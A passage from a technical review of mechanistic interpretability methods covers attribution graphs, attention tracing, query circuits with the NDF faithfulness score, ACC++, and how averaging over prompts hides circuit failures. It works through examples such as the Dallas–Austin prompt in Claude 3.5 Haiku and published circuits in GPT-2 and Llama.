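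Completeness can be high while the replacement score is low because small gaps at each step compound along a path. If features explain 80 per cent of the input at each of two steps, they explain only 64 per cent of the path. That is probably why per-layer transcoders, with their longer paths, score almost as well on completeness for the same prompt (0.78) but much worse on replacement (0.37). *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training CLTs, reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

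### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

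Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph, labelled its features and grouped related ones into "supernodes". Their "capital" supernode includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", another that also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong, and one that responds to words for "capital" in several languages. Despite these differences, the features seem to do the same job on this prompt.

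In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "Austin", partly by activating "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and the shortcut.

To test this, they went back to the original model and inhibited one supernode at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. They had chosen the labels and groups beforehand. The results were:

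- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also replaced the intermediate step with "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

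The swap is better evidence than the drop in "Texas". The interventions hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect in the graph is certain to appear within that range, but the final answer need not change, let alone to the right capital. However, Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero is often not enough to change an answer, so they use negative multiples. They suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also usually choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. The experiments therefore show that the "Texas" features can control the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on them rather than on the shortcut.

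### Testing the graphs more broadly

Ameisen and colleagues also ran tests that don't rely on selected examples. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured how much each downstream feature changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. This statistic compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, so the graphs were fairly good at ranking how strongly one feature affects another. Influence also predicted an ablation's effect on the model's output better than the feature's direct edge to the output did.

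A harder test makes the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compares the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The normalised squared error between them was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes could become very inaccurate, perhaps because the fixed denominators no longer scale large changes down. A claim that one feature activates another a layer or two later is therefore much better supported than a claim about a long chain.

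### Unplanned discoveries

The main attraction of an attribution graph is that it requires only a prompt and an output. The researcher doesn't need to guess the mechanism in advance, define a task or choose corrupted prompts.

Attribution graphs sometimes contradict researchers' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In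 the other half, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may lack the right features.

The graphs can also show separate routes to an answer. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, one route works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Other routes estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but ends as if the model had added 9 and 9. Inhibiting the final 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91. The routes are therefore separate, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what the model will answer when one of them fails.

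### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. On unusual prompts, error terms can make up most of the graph, and other problems would remain even with a perfect dictionary.

The most serious limitation is that a graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information the attention heads moved but not why. For example, one prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence just after the word "Aunt", and Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the heads attended to "Sally" because the word came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from option B but not how it recognised that option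 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for prompts like these.

A graph with fixed attention would also miss much of the circuit for identifying indirect objects. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so the graph could show the name movers copying "Mary" into the output, but not the step that rules out "John".

The graphs also include only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. When the model confidently makes up a fact about someone, it may do so because the "can't answer" features stayed off when they should have been on. To find these features, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". This comparison requires paired prompts, which the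 method otherwise avoids.

Even after pruning, the graphs are hard to read, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. This is partly because features tend to be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Researchers compensate by grouping features into supernodes, based on what seems to matter for the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The completeness and replacement scores therefore apply only to the full graphs, not to the diagrams that most readers see.

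Others have since worked on the grouping problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster nodes with less human labour. *ADAG* (2026) groups nodes automatically and describes each group in plain language. It also traces the model's own MLP neurons, so it needs no transcoder. Automation makes the grouping repeatable, but someone still has to check that the nodes in each group do the same job.

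### Explaining attention

In July 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that a head computes its attention score from two positions: the query, where the head is gathering information, and the key, where it might find some. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

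score = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>i</sub> a<sub>j</sub> (v<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>QK</sub> v<sub>j</sub>) + bias and error terms

Here i runs over the features at the query and j over those at the key. Each a is a feature's activation and each v is its direction in the residual stream. The matrix W<sub>QK</sub> is a fixed part of the head and determines which pairs of features raise the attention score and which lower it.

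Explaining a prompt also requires knowing which attention heads carried each edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to sparse autoencoders, which split the residual stream into features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, these edges run through the original MLPs, which are not linear, so an edge is no longer an exact share of a feature's input and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

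On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model began to predict other typical names for aunts. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to a wrong option changed the model's answer, but error terms hid most of how the model had computed it.

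They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. They had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 is 23. With fixed attention patterns, the graph would have shown information moving from "banana", but not that the heads moving it depended on whether the two words matched.

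Even this extension explains only attention scores, not the final attention pattern, where each weight depends on the scores at all positions. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and finding such cases still takes manual inspection.

Another method, Lorsa, gives attention its own interpretable units. It replaces an attention layer with many simpler heads, only some of which are active at a time. He, Wang and colleagues first proposed it in April 2025 and describe it in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2026). The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University later combined Lorsa with transcoders in what they call complete replacement models. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced that anyone can generate attribution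 graphs of this kind for the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the website Neuronpedia. Their example is the Dallas prompt, whose graph now includes attention nodes that list the pairs of features behind each shift of information.

Another approach is to change the model. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes extra training that leaves less than 0.5 per cent of the attention connections in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while preserving performance on pretraining data. This makes the graphs simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may not compute its answers the way the original did.

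### Execution traces

In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". An execution trace records the steps a program took on one input, but not the branches it would have taken on other inputs. Likewise, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show the model's general method for addition. The Dallas graph shows the model using the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but not how it stores facts about capitals in general. Explaining these general mechanisms requires studying many prompts together, for instance by merging their graphs.

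A trace can also mislead readers about the run it records, because it describes the computation in terms of the transcoder's features. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a kind of helix and add them by operations like rotation. The graphs for addition instead show separate features for different combinations of inputs. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. The features can then reproduce the right answer on every prompt without showing how the model represents the numbers it adds.

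## Tracing one prompt inside the original model

An attribution graph describes a model's run using features that a separate network learned. Two other methods explain single prompts using only the model's own heads and MLPs, so they don't require training a transcoder or allowing for its errors. Wu and Barez look for a query circuit, a small set of edges that reproduces the model's answer to one question. The second method, ACC++, explains why each attention head attended where it did.

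### Query circuits

Finding a query circuit begins like finding a task circuit, but without averaging scores across inputs. Wu and Barez corrupt the question, score every edge with EAP-IG, and keep the highest-scoring edges. Many of their experiments use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

These questions have no obvious corrupted version, so Wu and Barez keep the four options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuit should then contain the edges that relate the question to the options, but not those that only handle the multiple-choice format. If they had changed the option labels from letters to numbers, they would mostly have found edges that match labels.

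### Faithfulness on a single question

The usual faithfulness score divides by m(G) − m(∅), the amount by which the corruption changes the full model's margin for the right answer. This difference is normally well above zero over a whole dataset, but on a single question it can be close to zero or negative. Wu and Barez tried three marketing questions from MMLU and found that the score repeatedly went above 1 or below 0 as they added edges.

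Wu and colleagues saw the same thing in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. On one sentence, a circuit with 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.267, but larger circuits missed it by as much as 80. The extreme scores mostly came from sentences where the corruption barely changed the model's own margin. The gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences, so the scores were bad because they were divided by a tiny number.

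Wu and Barez replace the score with Normalized Deviation Faithfulness, or NDF:

NDF(C) = 1 − min( |m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)| , 1 )

This divides the size of the circuit's error, in either direction, by the effect of the corruption and caps the result at 1. The NDF is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the error is at least as large as the effect of the corruption.

One of the marketing questions shows the difference. Here m is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. It is −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 with the question removed, and 0.10 for a circuit of 5,000 edges. The two scores are

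f = (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16) = 0.26 / 0.12 ≈ 2.2

NDF = 1 − min(0.14 / 0.12, 1) = 0

The circuit favours the right answer, while the model slightly disfavours it, so an NDF of 0 seems fair. On another of the three questions, the model did better with the question removed (0.39) than with it present (0.17). The share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers means little there, but we can still measure how close the circuit comes to the model.

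The cap stops a few extreme values from dominating an average, but NDF still divides by the same small number. An error of 0.14 gives an NDF of 0 on the first question, but would give 0.67 on the third, where removing the question changes the margin by 0.43. A low NDF can therefore mean that the circuit is poor, or only that the corruption had little effect.

### Why one prompt gives a worse circuit

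Wu and Barez found that circuits made for single IOI sentences performed worse than a general circuit, although one would expect them to fit their own sentences better. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the single-sentence circuits recovered on average less than 50 per cent of the model's performance, while a circuit built from scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65 per cent. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first figure is an average over separate sentences and the second describes the dataset as a whole.

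They give two reasons. The first is gradient noise, which can give an edge a high score on one prompt even if it carries irrelevant information. Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of this noise. The second is that EAP-IG scores each edge separately and so ignores how edges combine.

Their own results don't fit the noise explanation well. When they averaged the scores from a prompt and nine paraphrases, the circuits were no better than those from the prompt alone. They suggest that averaging also lowers the scores of edges that only the original wording needs. Ten prompts may also be too few to remove much noise. Using up to 1,000 integration steps in EAP-IG didn't help either, so the problem isn't just a coarse approximation of the integral.

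Exact patching would avoid gradients. As Méloux and colleagues point out, an edge's effect is an exact quantity once the prompt and its corruption are fixed. The large variation they found between prompts makes a task-wide average hard to estimate, but it isn't an error in the explanation of any one prompt. But exact patching is slow. Wu and Barez report that ACDC took about five hours to find a circuit for one IOI sentence in GPT-2 Large, while EAP-IG took less than ten seconds. Exact patching would also leave the second problem unsolved.

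### Best-of-N sampling

Wu and Barez noticed that when the circuit from a prompt failed, a circuit from a paraphrase sometimes worked on the original prompt. Their explanation is that the scores separate important edges from trivial ones only roughly. Small differences then decide which edges make the cutoff, and some of the resulting combinations happen to work much better than others. Best-of-N sampling makes use of this:

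1. Write several paraphrases of the prompt (usually nine).
2. Score every edge separately on the original prompt and on each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit of the chosen size from each set of scores.
4. Run all the circuits on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest NDF.

GPT-4o rewrites each MMLU question, and Wu and Barez reorder the numbers in each arithmetic prompt. For IOI, the "paraphrases" are nine other sentences from the dataset, with different names and places.

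On MMLU, best-of-N circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges, or 1.3 per cent, had an average NDF of about 0.6. Wu and Barez describe this as recovering about 60 per cent of the model's performance on a question. More exactly, the circuits missed the model's margin by an average of about 40 per cent of the corruption's effect, with larger errors capped. EAP-IG on the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the total, to reach the same average. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges, or 0.3 per cent of the total, had an average NDF of 0.4.

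The best-of-N results show that circuits much smaller than the single-prompt ones can give similar outputs, but they don't yet show that the model relies on these smaller circuits. Without these results, one might have concluded from the single-prompt circuits that the model spreads its computation over half its connections.

### Explanation or lucky fit

Taking the best of ten raises the score even if the circuits are no better. If each circuit had an independent one-in-ten chance of matching the model by luck, at least one of the ten would match 65 per cent of the time. Best-of-N also uses the same prompt to choose the best circuit and to grade it. Wu and colleagues explain that a match on one prompt is weak evidence because a circuit can compute something quite different from the model and still give the same number on that prompt.

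The gain seems to come partly from having more attempts and partly from the paraphrases themselves. When Wu and Barez chose the best of ten random circuits on astronomy questions, NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Adding random noise to the original scores, or swapping some edges at random, produced some small, faithful circuits, but paraphrases worked better.

The circuits also share some edges. For one randomly chosen IOI sentence, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges: one from the original sentence, five from paraphrases, and one from scores averaged over 1,000 sentences. All seven shared 66 edges. Another 23 were in every circuit except the one from the original sentence, which suggests that a single prompt can miss edges that matter. Across sentences, the average Jaccard overlap was around 0.3. Two circuits of 500 edges with that overlap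 share about 230, while two random ones would share about 8. There seems to be a common core, but more than half of each circuit changes with the wording. I would trust the shared edges much more than the full list in the winning circuit.

Another test is to remove the circuit and keep everything else. The model's performance then collapses, as it should if the circuit is necessary. But it collapses for all the methods Wu and Barez tried, including those whose circuits don't work by themselves, so the test gives little reason to prefer the best-of-N circuit.

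The best evidence comes from a different kind of experiment, in which Wu and Barez took prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favours "he" or "she" in line with a stereotype, and built ten circuits for each prompt. They used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in the highest-NDF and lowest-NDF circuits, then set those features to zero. Over 32 prompts, this reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the highest-NDF circuits and 0.23 for the lowest, so the features found in higher-NDF circuits did have more influence on the answer. The effect on probability was small, however. Even with the highest-NDF circuits, the bias fell by only 0.06 from a starting value of 0.54. Wu and Barez had also kept only prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8.

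Choosing a circuit by its faithfulness score can also lead to the wrong choice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on four tasks in pretrained language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on held-out prompts. EAP-IG had the highest error rate, but its errors lowered held-out performance by only about one percentage point on average.

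Geng and colleagues trace the problem to the ablation. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, which affects some circuits more than others. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking became correct in 96. They studied task circuits and chose between them using 100 prompts. Best-of-N uses only one prompt, so it is even more vulnerable to this kind of mistake.

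A simple safeguard would be to choose the best circuit on the original prompt and then test it on paraphrases that weren't used in the search. A circuit that still matched the model would be a much better explanation, although it would then explain a small family of prompts rather than just one.

### How ACC++ traces attention

A query circuit can show that one head affects another without showing what information passes between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) look for that information using ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. ACC++ also explains why a head attended where it did, whereas attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns show only what the head moved.

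If x is the residual stream at the query position and y the stream at the key position, a head's attention score is x<sup>T</sup>W<sub>QK</sub>y, leaving aside details such as position encoding. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the fixed matrix W<sub>QK</sub> into pairs of directions:

x<sup>T</sup>W<sub>QK</sub>y = Σ<sub>k</sub> σ<sub>k</sub> (x · u<sub>k</sub>)(v<sub>k</sub> · y)

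Each pair raises the score when the query position has a large component along u<sub>k</sub> and the key position has a large component of the same sign along v<sub>k</sub>. The number σ<sub>k</sub> scales this effect. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs.

ACC++ then takes four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, such as a name mover that attends from the last word to "Mary".
2. Split the residual stream at the last word into the outputs of all the earlier components.
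3. Project each output onto each direction u<sub>k</sub>. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the head's attention to "Mary". Remove them one by one, starting from the top, until this attention falls below a threshold.

The removed signals become edges in the graph. ACC++ repeats the procedure for the signals at "Mary", using the directions v<sub>k</sub>, and then moves back to the heads that sent the signals. The trace starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and ends when no heads are left to explain.

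Step 4 measures the attention weight rather than the raw score because a token's share of attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose there are only two tokens, "Mary" and "John", with scores of 3 and 1. "Mary" then gets 88 per cent of the attention. Removing a signal that adds 2 to both scores leaves that share unchanged, but removing one that adds 2 only to "Mary" cuts it to 50 per cent. ACC, the predecessor of ACC++, used a linear stand-in for this relationship between scores and weights and picked up irrelevant components as a result.

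ACC++ keeps removing signals until the attention drops, so it also finds redundant signals, which testing signals one at a time would miss.

The threshold is k/d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With 15 tokens and k = 2.5, the threshold is 0.17, compared with an average weight of 0.07. A lower k gives a larger graph. Franco and colleagues chose the range for k by looking at how attention weights are distributed, and acknowledge having no principled rule.

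### Smaller graphs with partly readable edges

ACC++ graphs are much smaller than ACC graphs. The table gives averages per prompt. A node here is a component at a particular token position, so one head can appear several times.

| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
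| Indirect objects, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Gendered pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

The smaller graphs agree with earlier published circuits about as well as the ACC graphs do. They still meet the test in step 4, but that test concerns attention, not the model's answer. In a separate test on IOI, Franco and colleagues found that removing ACC++ signals affected performance more than removing random ones, while hardly changing the residual stream. This shows the signals affect the answer but, unlike a faithfulness score, it doesn't measure how much of the answer a whole graph accounts for.

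Most signals use only one channel, which makes them easier to describe. To label a signal, Franco and colleagues search a large collection of text for the token pairs that activate it most strongly, then use a language model to write a short description of what those pairs have in common. They give a second language model 20 of the strongest examples mixed with 20 random ones, and it classifies each by whether it fits the description. A signal counts as interpretable if the second model accepts the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones.

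By this standard, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is fairly low, since a description can beat chance and still be vague or partly wrong. The judge's median accuracy was 70, 65 and 60 per cent in the three models, against 50 for guessing. Earlier work reported 76 per cent for features from sparse autoencoders. Gemma is the largest of the three models and had the fewest readable signals, which is discouraging, but three models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

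Where the descriptions work, they show steps that fixed-attention graphs leave out. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 small mark "Kelly" with a signal described as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and this match causes a name mover head to attend from "to" to "Kelly".

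### What each method misses

ACC++ can show that an MLP sent a signal to a head, but not what made the MLP send it. The unexplained part can be a large share of the computation. Franco and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B an English sentence about Mary giving someone a book and a card, followed by its French translation up to the word "une". The model completes the French with "carte". Two heads that attend from "une" back to the English word "card" together supply about 19 per cent of the direct contributions to the logit for "carte". Four MLPs supply about 67 per cent, and the trace doesn't explain what drives them.

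The same limit affects the Dallas prompt. In Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ finds an MLP that directs a late head toward geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves information about "Austin" to the last word. Franco and colleagues describe no separate "Texas" step like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph. Gemma may not use such a step, or it may happen inside MLPs, where ACC++ can't detect it. The published diagram is also a selection from the full trace, which the researchers made with help from Claude.

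Query circuits include the edges into MLPs, and NDF measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model's output. But a list of 5,000 edges is hard to read, and it doesn't show what information any edge carries. Wu and Barez can add descriptions with sparse autoencoders, but none are public for individual attention heads, so they can't be sure which head a feature belongs to, and they still have to inspect the results by hand.

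The two methods also capture different parts of the computation. A query circuit depends on the corrupted prompt, so if that prompt leaves the options in place, the circuit can't show much about how the model processes the options by themselves. ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt, so it can include computation that would be the same for the original and corrupted prompts. But its graph may therefore contain routine processing, such as marking a word as a proper noun, alongside the steps that single out one answer.

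ACC++ is also faster. It needs one forward pass, which takes five to ten seconds per prompt on ordinary processors for the small models and about a minute on a high-end chip for Gemma-2 2B. Best-of-N with nine paraphrases takes about 132 seconds per MMLU question in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. ACC++ is fast enough for researchers to trace thousands of prompts separately and compare the results. Franco and colleagues did this for 3,000 IOI sentences and found that the circuits fell into distinct clusters in some models.

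## What averaging over prompts discards

The usual search for a task-level circuit averages each edge's scores over prompts before building the circuit, so the result would not show the clusters that Franco and colleagues found among circuits for single sentences. Averaging can also drop an edge that matters on only a few prompts, cancel effects with opposite signs, and lose information about where in the prompt an edge matters.

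### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts from the same task. On 80 of them, edge A adds 1.0 to the logit difference. On the other 20, edge A adds nothing and edge B adds 1.0 instead. Edge D adds 0.3 on every prompt.

| Edge | Effect on 80 prompts | Effect on the other 20 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the effects add up and corrupting every edge leaves a logit difference of zero, the full model has a logit difference of 1.3 on every prompt. A search limited to two edges will keep A and D. This circuit has a faithfulness of 1.3 / 1.3 = 1.00 on the 80 prompts and 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23 on the other 20. Its average logit difference is 1.1, so its overall faithfulness is 1.1 / 1.3 = 0.85. That passes the usual threshold of 80 per cent, although the circuit lacks the main edge for a fifth of the prompts.

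A circuit with A and B would score 0.77 on every prompt. It contains both main edges, and its lowest score is far higher than the other circuit's, but its average is lower and misses the threshold. Averaging therefore hides the failure on the 20 prompts and also gives the circuit that fails on them a higher score.

Suppose we add an edge E that contributes +0.5 on half the prompts in each group and −0.5 on the other half. Its mean is zero, so the search discards it. The full model's logit difference is now 1.8 on half the prompts and 0.8 on the other half, and the circuit with A and D is wrong by at least 0.5 on every prompt. Its overall faithfulness is still 0.85, because E doesn't change the full model's average logit difference. If we compute faithfulness for each prompt and then average, it rises to 0.99, because scores well above 1 offset scores well below it.

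### Published circuits, one prompt at a time

In 2024, two groups checked whether published circuits also failed on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit for indirect objects scored 87 per cent on average, but the middle half of its scores on single prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The outliers probably come from prompts where the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so they mean little, but the wide middle range is harder to dismiss.

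The scores were also consistently higher for sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John") than for those that name the recipient first. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to test both the average and the worst case.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked directly for the worst cases. They tested circuits for three tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year, and naming the next parameter in a Python function's docstring. For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts to make a million pairs. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is zero when the two agree exactly.

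| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst case for indirect objects, where Sean gives a basketball to someone, the model's top answer was "Tiffany", the correct answer, and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight objects in the data. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only when the object is romantic. If so, those parts would be a real example of edge B.

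The evidence for this is fairly weak, however. The ten worst pairs contain only six different prompts, and five of the pairs share one corrupted prompt, so some of the damage probably came from the corruption. The test was also harsher than the original because it allowed the corrupted prompt to mention a different place and object, whereas the original changed only the names. The circuit's mean divergence was already high, so it did badly on typical pairs as well as rare ones. The later-year circuit did better, matching the model's top answer even in its ten worst pairs.

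### Two tasks in one circuit

The search in the worked example lost edge B because it could keep only two edges. A larger circuit would include both A and B but would not show that they belong to separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues studied this problem by mixing tasks that a model handles differently.

One of their tasks is addition, as in "10 + 50 =". Another is entity binding. For example, given that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, the model must output what box D contains. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 600 addition prompts, 600 entity-binding prompts, or 300 of each. Each circuit kept the top 5 per cent of the model's edges, and they measured its faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

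| Prompts used in the search | Addition (EAP-IG) | Entity binding (EAP-IG) | Addition (EAP) | Entity binding (EAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 | 0.92 | −0.13 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.08 |

The circuits that EAP-IG found for addition and entity binding each failed on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for them. Yet the circuit found from mixed prompts did as well on addition as the addition circuit and better on entity binding than the entity-binding circuit, so one cannot tell from its faithfulness that it covers two mechanisms.

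Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. So it is mostly a combination of the two circuits rather than a third mechanism that serves both tasks. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains just 43 per cent of the addition circuit's edges. It is still as faithful on addition as the addition circuit, so the model either doesn't need the missing edges or can use others instead.

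With plain EAP, the mixed circuit kept addition and largely lost entity binding. Rai and colleagues tested other pairs of tasks and two more models, and found merged circuits in all ten cases with EAP-IG and in seven of nine with EAP. Exact patching also produced a merged circuit in the one case they could feasibly test. Merging is common, but a search can drop one of the mechanisms, so researchers can't assume either outcome.

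They also varied the proportions of the two tasks in steps of 10 per cent. In Llama with EAP-IG, the mixed circuits stayed close to the single-task ones at every proportion. In GPT-2 small, they mixed indirect-object prompts with a task of continuing a repeated sequence. When indirect-object prompts made up 30 per cent of the mix, the mixed circuit reached 88 per cent of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on them, and at 40 per cent it matched the dedicated circuit.

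These results suggest that fairly uncommon mechanisms can survive averaging if the circuit is large enough. But a circuit with 5 per cent of the edges has about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small and roughly 50,000 in Llama, far more than anyone can read. The experiment also gives no evidence about mechanisms that a model uses on 1 per cent of prompts.

The experiment shows what a circuit search may do when its prompts need different mechanisms. Because addition and entity binding are clearly different tasks, it doesn't show how often prompts within an ordinary task need different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues examined that separately, using variants of the same task.

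### Effects that cancel

Edge E vanished from the worked example because its effects had opposite signs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure this with a cancellation ratio. If I(n; x) is the effect of patching component n on prompt x, the ratio is

1 − |Σ<sub>x</sub> I(n; x)| / Σ<sub>x</sub> |I(n; x)|

The ratio is 0 when all the effects have the same sign, as for edge A, and 1 when they cancel completely, as for edge E. Kramár and colleagues found that effects often partly cancelled on indirect-object prompts in models of various sizes. They did not measure how many important components an ordinary average would miss as a result.

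Their remedy is to average the absolute values of the scores. Edge E then has a mean of 0.5, second to edge A, so a two-edge circuit contains A and E. This circuit is wrong by an average of 0.5 per prompt, compared with 0.6 for the circuit with A and D. But its overall faithfulness is 0.62, compared with 0.85 for A and D. A researcher using overall faithfulness, the usual score, would therefore choose the circuit with A and D, even though it is further from the model on average. Taking absolute values also doesn't help edge B, whose mean is still 0.2.

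Absolute values also make noise harder to remove. An edge with no real effect might have estimated scores that are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. As the number of prompts grows, its ordinary mean approaches zero, but its mean absolute score approaches about 0.4. That would rank it above edge D, and adding more prompts would not fix this. Kramár and colleagues deal with such false positives by using the fast scores only to make a shortlist, which they then check with exact patching.

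### Scores at different tokens

Most automated searches also sum an edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt. The hand-made circuit for identifying indirect objects specified the token positions where each head acts, but an automated circuit usually shows only that a head matters.

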